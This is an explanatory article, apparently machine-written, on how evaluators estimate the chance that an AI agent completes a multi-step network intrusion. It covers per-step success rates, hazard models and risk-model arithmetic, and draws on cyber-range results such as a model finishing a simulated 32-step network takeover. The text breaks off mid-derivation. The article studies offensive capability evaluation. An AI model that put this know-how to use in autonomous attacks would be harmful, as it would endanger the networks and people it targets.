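# Per-step reliability and error compounding in multi-stage AI intrusion attempts

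## What is being multiplied, and what does the multiplication assume?

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network that the attacker carries through to an objective, such as copying protected records or taking control of every machine. It takes many steps in sequence, most of which depend on the result of an earlier one. Per-step reliability is the rate at which an attacker succeeds at each step. Error compounding is the process by which modest failure rates on the steps produce a high failure rate for the whole intrusion.

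Evaluators usually know more about how well an AI system performs each step of an intrusion than about how well it completes a whole one. Testing one step is quick and inexpensive, while a complete intrusion is long and the system may fail every attempt. Evaluators therefore often multiply the system's success rates on the individual steps and treat the product as its chance of completing the intrusion.

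### Agents, ranges and runs

The attacker in such a test is an AI agent, a language model that chooses actions as well as writing text. The model reads a description of the goal, picks a command or tool, reads the result, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a limit on the run. The software that makes this loop possible is called the scaffold, or harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, counts the control loop, the closed environment where tools run, the memory, and the logic for retrying after an error among the scaffold's parts. It also reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. A success rate therefore describes the model and scaffold together.

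Evaluators run these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built and divided into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. The range is easier than a real target in at least two ways. TechInformed (2026) reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, which covers a joint British and American test, that the network is deliberately vulnerable and that the evaluators gave the agent its initial access.

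A step is one checkable unit of progress, and a phase is a broader stage such as initial access or lateral movement (going from one machine to others). A run is one attempt at the whole task, ending in success, failure or an exhausted budget. A trajectory is the record of everything the agent did in a run and the responses it got. The end-to-end success rate is the share of runs that reach the final objective. In AISI's spring 2026 test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, the model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, an end-to-end rate of 30%, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The seven unfinished runs therefore averaged about 18 steps. If many of them stopped at the same step, that step would be a bottleneck.

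Every such figure also depends on the token budget, the maximum number of tokens (words or word fragments) the model may read and write in one run. In an earlier comparison of seven models on two ranges, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no extra technical skill required of the operator. A larger budget lets the model make more attempts at a failing step, so a per-step rate is incomplete without the budget used to measure it.

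### The kill chain

Security practitioners have long seen an intrusion as a series of steps that must all succeed. The standard statement of this view is *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by the Lockheed Martin researchers Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011). They took the term "kill chain" from American military targeting doctrine, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It is called a chain because a deficiency at any point interrupts the entire process. They divided an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. An intruder must complete the first six before pursuing the original aim. For a defender, they concluded, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary."

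The argument was that an attacker must succeed at every step of a single intrusion, contrary to the common pessimistic view that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must always succeed. It also took into account that determined attackers come back. In the paper's example campaign, defenders block the delivery of an attack in December and discover an exploit for which they have no defence. In March the attackers return with the same exploit and a new means of delivery, which gets past the earlier detections. By June the defenders have countermeasures in place from the second phase to the sixth. Defenders learn something useful from each attempt, provided that the attackers reuse their tools.

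The argument is qualitative and implies little about probabilities. If every step is necessary, the end-to-end success rate cannot be higher than the rate on the weakest step. How much lower it is depends on whether failures at different steps occur in the same runs, which the image of a chain leaves open.

### The chain rule and the independence product

Write A₁ for the event that a run completes step 1, A₂ for step 2, and so on up to Aₙ. The chain rule of probability gives the end-to-end rate exactly:

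P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is a conditional rate, the success rate on a step among runs that completed every earlier step. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs complete the first step and 48 of those 60 complete the second. The conditional rate on the second step is 80%, and 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, the share of runs that completed both. This calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because it only counts runs. For the same reason, it predicts nothing new about the system under test. Estimating the conditional rate on step 30 requires observing runs that reach step 30, and if enough runs got that far, the evaluator could measure the end-to-end rate almost directly.

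Evaluators who lack such runs put something else in the empty places. They prepare the network as it would look if all the earlier steps had gone well, start the agent there, and measure how often it completes the next step. This is the standalone rate. Writing rᵢ for the standalone rate on step i, the prediction becomes

P(success) ≈ r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

and this is the independence product. It has the same shape as the chain rule, which may be why people pass from one to the other without noticing, but it is true only if each standalone rate equals the conditional rate whose place it takes.

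An agent's success rate on a step may depend on whether it reached that step during a run or started there fresh. An agent that has worked through half a network may know things about it that a fresh agent does not, but it may also carry a long record of dead ends or an undetected mistake. The runs that reach step 20 are also a selected group. If some networks are easier than others, most of the surviving runs will be on easy ones, so their success rate on step 20 will be higher than in a test across all networks. These effects push in different directions, and the arithmetic does not determine which is larger.

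The per-step success rate and the step count have to come from the same division of the task. If an agent completes a step 90% of the time and an evaluator splits that step into three equal parts, the rate on each part must be about 96.5% for the total to stay the same. Thirty-two steps at 90% and ninety-six smaller steps at about 96.5% therefore both give an overall success rate of about 3.4%. Applying the 90% rate to all ninety-six smaller steps would wrongly give 0.004%.

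### The same rule in reliability engineering

Engineers have multiplied reliabilities in this way since the Second World War. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace the practice to the German V-1 missile. The first ten all failed, exploding at launch or coming down too early, despite high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a consultant to the project, worked out that if a system functions only when all its components do, its reliability is the product of theirs, so a machine with enough parts can be unreliable even if every part is good. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) gives some of the credit to Eric Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. The result is still usually known as Lusser's law, or as the formula for a series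 system.

The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines units as being in series when the failure of any one of them before the mission ends brings down the system. If their reliabilities are also independent, the system's reliability is the product of theirs. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, from the US standards institute NIST, limits its models to components that nobody repairs. In an intrusion test, these assumptions make every failure terminal, meaning that the run cannot succeed however many more tries the agent gets. That suits a missile in flight better than an agent, which can often type the command again. The product leaves out recovery, in which the agent notices an error and restores a state from which it can still finish, and recovery can change the answer a great deal.

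NIST also lists models for parallel systems, which survive as long as enough of their parts do. If two independent components can each do a job and each works 90% of the time, at least one works 99% of the time. A network with two separate ways into its next segment is a parallel system. Multiplying the success rates along one listed path treats it as a series system and gives a result that is too low, even if every rate is right and every failure is independent. This is less of a problem for a range with a fixed list of necessary steps than for a real network, where an attacker may not need any particular step.

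### How steep the product is

If every step has the same success rate p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. The table below shows this chance for 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones. The last column gives the number of steps after which the chance of having made no error falls to one half.

| Rate on each step | Predicted rate over 32 steps | Steps until the prediction reaches 50% |
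|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 19% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

An agent that gets 90% of individual steps right is predicted to complete a 32-step task only 3.4% of the time. Small errors in the per-step estimate also compound. If an evaluator estimates 92% when the true rate is 90%, the prediction doubles to 6.9%. An estimate from 100 trials at a true rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and per-step rates of 87% and 93% give end-to-end predictions of 1.2% and 9.8%. Sampling noise alone can therefore move the prediction about eightfold when an analyst applies a single estimated rate to all 32 steps.

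The last column comes from turning the formula around. Setting p to the power H equal to a target success rate s, and solving for H, gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

which is the number of steps over which an agent with per-step rate p keeps an overall rate of s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, prove it on two assumptions, which they compare to ones that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had made. The accuracy on each step must be independent of the others and constant throughout the task, and the model must never correct itself, so that any single error fails the task. They offer the formula as an illustration, and their own experiments show accuracy per step falling as a task goes on.

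When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, the horizon H for a 50% chance of completing the whole task is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles the length of task within reach. An agent whose per-step rate rises from 50% to 71%, then to 84%, 92% and 96%, makes smaller and smaller gains on any single-step test, while its horizon doubles each time, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16. In intrusions, a flattening curve on a test of separate skills would therefore be compatible with steady growth in the length of attack that the agent can finish.

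The formula can also give the average per-step rate from the end-to-end rate, and a rough end-to-end rate is enough for a fairly precise estimate. Claude Mythos Preview's 30% end-to-end rate on 32 steps corresponds to 96.3% per step if the assumptions hold. That 30% comes from only three successes in ten attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, but the implied per-step rate only ranges from 92% to 99%. Predicting the end-to-end rate from a per-step rate is much less precise, because small differences in a high per-step rate become large differences over many steps.

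### A constant hazard

The same idea has a continuous-time version in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The hazard is the chance of failing at the next moment, given survival so far. For an agent in an intrusion, this is the probability that the run fails at its next step. If the hazard is the same at every step, the share of surviving runs decays exponentially.

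In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing per minute of work measured in human time, is roughly constant. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested models on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning and recorded how long each task takes a human. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that a model completes half the time. If the hazard is constant, this horizon is the agent's half-life, and three predictions follow. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon at any success rate p is ln(p) / ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon.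 An hour's work has the same predicted success rate whether it is described as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, which removes the difficulty about step size.

The measured horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough to 0.32, given the noise. He found that exponential curves fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have one more adjustable parameter, though he ran no formal comparison and called for one. He inferred from the fit that long tasks may consist of many necessary subtasks and that agents may be poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, both of which bear directly on intrusions. He called this evidence indirect and did not know whether the pattern would hold on other kinds of task.

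In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his earlier hypothesis of a constant hazard was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a generalisation of the exponential with a shape parameter k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as a task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. If the hazard does fall, the constant-hazard model underestimates an agent's success rate on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and overestimates it on shorter ones. Ord also warned that the data barely distinguish the Weibull curve from METR's, even though the two differ twentyfold on the length of task that an agent can complete 99% of the time.

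Even the falling hazard may be an artefact of averaging, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to the original paper. If half of all target networks are easy, with a 99% success rate on every step, and half are hard, with 80%, the hazard is constant within each network. But the average hazard across all runs still in progress falls from 10.5% on the first step to 3.0% after ten steps and 1.3% after twenty, because most runs on hard networks have already failed. The end-to-end success rate over 32 steps is 36%, whereas an evaluator who raised the average first-step success rate of 89.5% to the 32nd power would predict 2.9%.

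Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the footnote's claim. A success curve that falls with task length, measured across varied tasks, can show a declining hazard even when the hazard within every task is constant or rising, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases. Repeated runs of the same task can, under certain assumptions. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a 32-step task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a 64-step task succeeds. If the hazard rises within a task, the long run is less likely to succeed than the two short runs are to both succeed, because the hazard is higher in its second half.

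When Zhao applied the comparison to METR's data, he found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the later release, the result depended on the source of the human times, and when he kept only tasks that humans had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. These results all assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued, which the data cannot test because METR never observed the same task at two lengths. A constant hazard remains a convenient baseline, but the direction in which agents depart from it is unsettled.

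### What the separate rates allow on their own

The imaginary easy and hard networks are one case of a more general result. If an evaluator knows the standalone success rate on each of n steps but not how failures on different steps are related, the end-to-end rate can be as high as the lowest standalone rate. It can be as low as the sum of the rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative. These limits hold for any pattern of dependence.

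If an agent attempts a ten-step intrusion on 100 networks and each step works on 90 of them, the end-to-end success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how the failures overlap. If the same ten networks defeat the agent at every step, it succeeds on the other 90, for a rate of 90%. If step 1 fails on the first ten networks, step 2 on the next ten, and so on, every network stops the agent once and the rate is zero. Testing each step separately gives 90% in both cases. Multiplying the ten rates gives 35%, which assumes that the steps are independent, and preferring that figure to others in the range requires a further argument.

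The range of possible end-to-end rates narrows when per-step rates are very high, mainly because the lower bound rises. For 32 steps at 99%, the end-to-end rate must lie between 68% and 99%, and independence gives 72%. For 32 steps at 99.9%, it must lie between 96.8% and 99.9%, and independence gives a rate almost exactly at the lower bound. The true rate can therefore be well above the product if failures cluster in the same runs, but only slightly below it if they fall in different runs. For 32 steps at 90%, the true rate could be as low as zero or as high as 90%, which is 26 times the 3.4% that the product gives.

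These limits hold however the failures are related, but they assume that the agent would achieve its standalone rate at each step of a real run if it reached that step properly. If the clutter of a long run lowered a 99% rate to 97% at every step, multiplying the rates over 32 steps would give an end-to-end rate of 38%, far below the 68% floor calculated from the standalone rates.

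## How do AI risk models use the product, and how far off can it be?

Some researchers multiply phase probabilities to estimate how much damage AI-assisted intrusions will do in a year. The research organisation SaferAI led two papers on this. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind they estimate four numbers:

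yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

AI could raise any of the four. The third comes from multiplying the probabilities of the attack's phases.

### Splitting an attack into phases

The phases come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as initial access, lateral movement and exfiltration (moving stolen data out of the network). Murray and colleagues considered a more detailed alternative, an attack tree, which maps the possible routes through one particular network. They rejected it because no single network represents a whole class of targets, little data exist at that level of detail, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers.

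A tactic enters the model only if failing at it would end the attack. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also exclude any step whose failure an earlier step already covers, since counting one failure twice makes the product too low. The cyber models often leave out defence evasion or set it to 100% because each phase's probability already includes the risk of being caught during that phase. They often set reconnaissance to 100% as well, because an attacker who fails there never launches the attack, and the model counts this as one fewer attempt.

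Each tactic gets a single probability, even if the attacker has to use it many times. For example, an intruder may move between machines ten times, and the experts estimate the chance that all the necessary moves succeed. The modellers don't have to choose a step size, but the experts have to do the compounding in their heads, which Murray and colleagues concede may make the estimates worse.

The experts estimate the chance of success at each tactic given success at the one before, so the probability of the whole attack is

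P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(sₙ given sₙ₋₁)

where sᵢ is success at tactic i. This is close to the exact chain rule and does not assume that phases fail independently. The difference is that it conditions on one earlier tactic and the chain rule conditions on all of them. The two agree if nobody can succeed at a tactic without having succeeded at every earlier one, which is roughly how Murray and colleagues justify the shortcut. They also allow tactics to occur in a different order or more than once, though, and then the agreement is no longer guaranteed. In practice a bigger worry is whether experts really supply conditional probabilities when someone asks for them.

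### Phases with more than one way through

A phase may contain several techniques, and the model needs a rule for combining them. If the attacker needs every technique, the model multiplies their probabilities, as it does for the phases themselves. Engineers call this an AND gate. If any one technique is enough and the attacker can try them all, the model uses an OR gate, which for two independent techniques with probabilities a and b gives

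P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Murray and colleagues add a third rule, CHOICE, for cases where any technique would do but the attacker can only try one.

Suppose two ways into a network work against 40% and 30% of targets. An attacker who can try both gets in 58% of the time if the two ways are independent, while one who must pick gets in at most 40% of the time. If the targets that resist the first way also tend to resist the second, the chance of getting in by trying both falls from 58% towards 40%. Shared causes of failure therefore make an estimate that assumes independence too high for an OR gate and too low for an AND gate, where that estimate is the product.

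The choice of gate matters more as the chain gets longer. Suppose an attack has three phases, each with two independent routes that each work half the time. A modeller who lists only one route per phase predicts a 12.5% chance of success (0.5³). With an OR gate at each phase, the prediction is 42% (0.75³), more than three times as high. In the scenario below, Murray and colleagues deliberately allow only one kind of initial access, so the result applies to attackers who use that route and gives little information about those who could switch to another.

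### A ransomware attack with numbers

The worked example is a criminal group of about ten people that attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data, encrypts their files and demands a ransom. The probabilities assume that attackers get no useful help from AI. They come from industry reports, incident data and an expert reviewer's judgement, and each has a low and a high value at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

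| Phase | Most likely | Low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and resource development | 100% each | no range |
| Initial access | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70% to 90% |
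| Impact (encryption) | 80% | 60% to 90% |
| **Product of the phases** | **6.4%** | **0.11% to 43%** |

The most likely success rates for the phases multiply to 6.4%, so about fifteen attacks in sixteen fail even though no single phase has a rate below 50%. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages around $550,000, so the expected ransom per successful attack is $165,000. Recovery costs add about $650,000, for a total loss of roughly $0.8 million. With ten such groups making 200 attempts each per year, the yearly loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million.

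Multiplying the low estimates for every phase gives a rate almost 400 times smaller than multiplying the high ones. The plausible range is narrower, because either extreme requires every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues find that range with Monte Carlo simulation, fitting a probability distribution to each estimate and drawing thousands of random samples. They treat the single multiplication as an illustration.

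The modelers also check the result against outside figures. At 6.4%, each group completes about 13 attacks a year and collects $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. All ten groups collect about $21 million, a small part of the $813 million in worldwide ransom payments that the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024. These checks are loose, but an unchecked product could be wrong by a factor of ten without anybody noticing.

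### What AI adds to the probabilities

To estimate how AI changes each number, the authors tie it to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each phase, the authors ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker using that system would be to get through the phase. They repeat this for easier and harder tasks to get a curve that relates benchmark score to probability.

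Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each expert was asked about five tasks for each of ten factors, or 50 estimates. To limit the work, the authors did not ask about any factor already at 85% or above. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. Both groups answered for the ransomware scenario, and the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But the humans predicted a much larger rise in total losses than the simulated experts did, mainly because they expected more attackers, more attempts and more damage per attack.

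Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values gives a success rate of about 11% for attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and about 14% for attackers with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. By these estimates, even the stronger AI would only about double a ransomware group's success rate compared with having no AI.

Conditioning every phase on the same benchmark score also accounts for some of the correlation between errors in different phases, because a more capable AI tends to be better at several phases at once. The score cannot account for correlation that comes from differences between targets.

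### Two estimates of one success rate, sevenfold apart

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses expected yearly harm as a common unit for comparing the danger thresholds that AI companies set for their own models. For cyberattacks, it takes its structure and some of its numbers from the SaferAI work. An appendix lists phase probabilities for six kinds of attack, including domain compromise, in which the attacker takes over the system that controls accounts and permissions across a company's network. The probabilities for domain compromise are 1.00 for reconnaissance, 0.60 for initial access, 0.50 for execution, 0.70 for privilege escalation, 0.65 for lateral movement, 0.90 for collection, 0.85 for exfiltration and 0.80 for impact. Their product is 0.084.

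Anterola and colleagues use 0.60 rather than 0.084 in their harm calculation, because Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in 6 of 10 runs. It had finished 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation. The paper states that 0.084 and 0.60 estimate the same quantity, that they differ about sevenfold, and that the reason is an "open modelling question".

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the true rate on the range were 8.4%, six or more successes in ten runs would happen about once in 19,000 evaluations. Uncertainty about the phases that matter most on the range doesn't explain much of it either. When the authors varied lateral movement between 0.50 and 0.80 and exfiltration between 0.70 and 0.95, the product stayed between 0.05 and 0.12.

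Anterola and colleagues copied the column from the ransomware scenario above, which probably explains the gap. The column describes a human gang without useful AI, while the 0.60 describes an advanced AI agent. They acknowledge that ransomware is a poor match for domain takeover and call the column a placeholder. They also left out two of the original phases, discovery and command-and-control. Including them would lower the product to 0.064 and widen the gap to more than ninefold.

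The product rises from 0.084 to 0.19 if we instead use the values the simulated experts gave for an AI that solves every benchmark task. That is probably the fairer comparison for Mythos Preview, since Anterola and colleagues report that the best models had reached about 93% on Cybench, although they were still far from solving all of BountyBench. The older values therefore explain a good part of the gap, but the range result is still about three times higher.

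The attack on the range is also easier than the attack in the column. The evaluators give the agent its initial access, so that phase should be at 1.00. The impact phase covers whether endpoint software stops the encryption and whether the victim can restore its files from backups, neither of which affects a takeover. The range also has no active defenders, whereas the 50% for execution reflects the chance that antivirus software or a monitoring team stops the attacker's code. The table shows the product as these three changes are made one after another, first to the no-AI values and then to the values for an AI that solves every benchmark task. The multiples in brackets show how many times larger 0.60 still is than the product.

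| Changes so far | No-AI values | AI values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 (7.2×) | 0.19 (3.2×) |
| Initial access granted | 0.14 (4.3×) | 0.24 (2.5×) |
| Impact phase removed | 0.17 (3.4×) | 0.29 (2.1×) |
| Execution never blocked | 0.35 (1.7×) | 0.48 (1.2×) |

Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so both figures in the last row are consistent with the range result. This reconciliation is plausible but unproven, because setting execution to 100% is the most generous choice and including the two missing phases would lower every figure in the table by about a quarter. Still, differences between the two attacks are enough to explain most of the gap without assuming that multiplying the success rates is invalid.

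Correlation between phases is the other possible source of error, and Anterola and colleagues say their model neglects it. This is odd, because they define each phase's probability as conditional on success in all the earlier phases, which makes the product exact by the chain rule. Correlation can cause an error only if the probabilities in the column don't meet that definition.

Murray and colleagues' estimates for the ransomware scenario may not fully account for the attacker's success in earlier phases. They do assume that those phases succeeded. The lateral movement figure, for example, assumes that the attacker already has high privileges. But for execution, discovery and lateral movement they cite the same statistic, that about half of companies have advanced monitoring software. Firms with that software are more likely to stop an attack at execution, so fewer than half of the firms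 where an attacker reaches lateral movement should have it. Using the same share for all three phases counts the same defence against the attacker three times.

Even so, correlation cannot explain the whole gap, because the end-to-end rate cannot exceed the lowest rate in the column. For the no-AI values, the lowest rate is 0.50, at execution, which is still below 0.60.

Another problem is that the 0.60 is used to estimate harm to real companies, which have defenders and do not give attackers initial access. Anterola and colleagues describe the range result as the best available public proxy for autonomous attack capability but caution that it does not directly estimate operational success. The SaferAI income check shows how much difference this can make. A ransomware group that succeeded in 60% of 200 attempts would collect about $20 million a year, or $2 million per member, while the LockBit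 affiliate cited by Murray and colleagues allegedly extorted $1.9 million over three years. For an advanced AI agent attacking defended companies, the success rate is probably between 0.084 and 0.60.

### Small errors in the same direction

If eight phase estimates are each 20% too low, their product is 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, times the true value, which is roughly one-sixth of what it should be. Each estimate would still look reasonable on its own, like an expert's estimate of 56% when the true probability is 70%.

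Independent errors distort the product much less, because some of them cancel. If each of the eight estimates is typically off by 20%, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. An error of a factor of six needs a common cause, such as an expert who is pessimistic about attackers in general, or a data source that overstates defences at every phase. Murray and colleagues account for differences in experts' optimism by drawing all the phase values in each simulated sample from one expert. Had they drawn each phase from a randomly chosen expert, the errors would have partly cancelled and the final range would have looked too narrow. Their method can't correct a bias that all the experts share.

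To close the sevenfold gap, the geometric mean of the seven uncertain phase probabilities would have to rise from 70% to 93%. The same relative error in every phase cannot explain the gap, because raising each probability by the necessary third would push collection, exfiltration and impact above 100%. Those three phases already multiply to 0.61, so the whole gap comes from the other four: initial access, execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement.

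The same appendix has another sign that the problem grows with the length of the chain. Besides the phase columns, Anterola and colleagues give a baseline success rate for attackers without AI, which they chose for each kind of attack as a whole.

| Kind of attack | Phases below 100% | Product of phases | Baseline for the whole attack | Baseline ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential phishing | 2 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 1 |
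| Business email fraud | 3 | 0.168 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Ransomware against small firms | 6 | 0.037 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Domain compromise | 7 | 0.084 | 0.50 | 6 |
| Attacks through undisclosed software flaws | 7 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 14 |
| National-scale compromise | 7 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 24 |

The columns agree for short chains but not for long ones. The comparison involves neither AI nor a cyber range, so neither can explain the difference. We can't tell from it which column is right, because the authors set the baseline rates, the numbers of attempts and the losses together so that the total came to $500 billion a year, the figure they used for global cybercrime.

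Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an attempt. For domain compromise, the baseline has 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and a loss of $4 million per success, for a total of $100 billion. With a success rate of 0.084, the same loss would take about 300,000 attempts. Both could be accurate if the first counts only serious, well-prepared attacks and the second also counts every attack that fails early. Combining a success rate from one model with a number of attempts from another can therefore make the yearly loss several times too high or too low, even if each number is correct in its own model.

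Using 0.084 in place of 0.60 for enterprise ransomware and data theft lowers the AI-enabled harm in those two categories from $18 billion a year to $2.5 billion, but lowers the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because most of it comes from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume attacks. Even the lower total is far above the $1 billion reference level that Anterola and colleagues take from Californian law. The sevenfold error matters far more to a model that covers only long intrusions, because its whole result would be wrong by the same factor.

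## Do an agent's steps fail independently?

Multiplying per-step success rates gives the correct end-to-end rate only if success on one step has no bearing on the next. Agents break this assumption in two ways. A problem such as a refusal or a missing tool can affect a whole run, so its steps tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the end-to-end rate above the product. An uncorrected error can also make later steps harder, which lowers the end-to-end rate. Whether the product is too low or too high depends partly on how the evaluator measured the rates.

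### Causes that affect a whole run

Suppose an agent completes each of two steps at rate p. Let X be 1 if a run completes the first step and 0 if not, and let Y be the same for the second. Writing E for the average over runs,

P(both) = E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

= p² + Cov(X, Y)

When the two steps tend to succeed in the same runs, the covariance is positive and the true rate is higher than p². Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a coin. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each has a 50% success rate and the product is 25%, but the agent completes both half the time. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the separate rates and their product are unchanged, but the agent never completes both.

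Refusals could keep an agent's steps from failing independently in an intrusion. Suppose a model refuses one request in five, a refusal at the start ends the run, and the model otherwise completes each step 97% of the time. An evaluator who tests 20 steps separately risks a refusal in every test, so they measure a success rate of 77.6% per step and predict an end-to-end rate of 0.6%. In a full run, the model can refuse only at the start, so it finishes about 44% of the time.

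The effect is still large when the shared cause is milder. Suppose half of all runs have a 99.5% success rate on every step and the other half have 90.5%. The average is 95%, and an evaluator who raises it to the 20th power predicts that 36% of runs will complete 20 steps. But 90% of the good runs and 14% of the bad ones finish, which makes 52% overall, 16 percentage points more than predicted. The correlation between any two steps is only 0.043, and an evaluator would need about 2,000 runs to detect a correlation that small in a single pair of steps.

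When a shared cause raises or lowers the success rates of all 20 steps together, the whole chain succeeds at least as often as it would if the steps were independent with the same average rates, because the average of the 20th powers is never less than the 20th power of the average. Positive correlation between pairs of steps doesn't guarantee this because, as Lin and colleagues note, pairwise correlations don't determine the joint probability of more than two steps.

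They also derive how far the conditional rate on a step departs from its overall rate:

conditional rate − p = ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R) / R)

Here p is the share of runs that would complete the step if all of them attempted it, R is the share that completed every earlier step, and ρ is the correlation between completing this step and having completed all the earlier ones. If p is 90% and ρ is 0.1, the success rate among runs that reach the step is 93% when half the runs have survived and 99% when only a tenth have. A weak correlation therefore matters much more late in a long intrusion, when few runs are left.

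Shared causes create covariance between steps only if they vary between runs. A model's general competence varies in data pooled from several models, and a network's difficulty varies in data pooled from several networks. Both are constant when an evaluator runs one model repeatedly on one range, so any covariance must come from things that still vary, such as a refusal that happens some of the time or an early choice of plan. Shared causes should therefore distort a prediction about many different targets more than a prediction about repeated attempts on The Last Ones.

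### Errors that carry forward

If every error ends the run, no error can affect later steps. An error can propagate only if the check on its step doesn't catch it. For example, an agent may get into the right machine but draw a wrong conclusion about what is on it, and a check that only records whether it got in will mark the step as complete.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their risk models, where each phase either succeeds or fails. The quality of what an attacker learns during reconnaissance can vary greatly and affects the chances of success in later phases, but a single probability for reconnaissance does not capture that variation.

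Suppose an agent completes each step 99% of the time until it makes a hidden mistake. Each completed step carries a 5% chance of such a mistake, which the agent never discovers and which lowers its success rate to 80% on every later step. Testing each step on its own, with no earlier mistake, would give 99% per step and predict an 82% success rate over 20 steps. The true end-to-end rate is 39%. About a quarter of the runs that reach the last step contain a hidden mistake, so the success rate on that step is 94% instead of 99%.

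An evaluator could instead let every run continue to the end, helping it past any step it fails but leaving hidden mistakes in place. The average success rate then falls from 99% on the first step to 87% on the last, and multiplying the averages for all the steps gives 19%. This is less than half the agent's true rate, because the averages spread the damage done by hidden mistakes over all runs when it is concentrated in some of them. The product of the standalone rates is more than twice the true rate, because those rates miss this damage.

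An evaluator could avoid the problem by marking a step complete only if the run could still succeed afterwards, but Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can observe this during the run.

### A derivation with the wrong sign

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, claim that positively correlated errors make success on long tasks much less likely than independent errors do. Their appendix assumes that each of T steps fails with probability ε and that failures on any two steps have covariance ρε², with ρ above zero. They correctly show that the number of failed steps then has variance

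Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε²

so it varies more from run to run than it would if the steps were independent. They conclude that

P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

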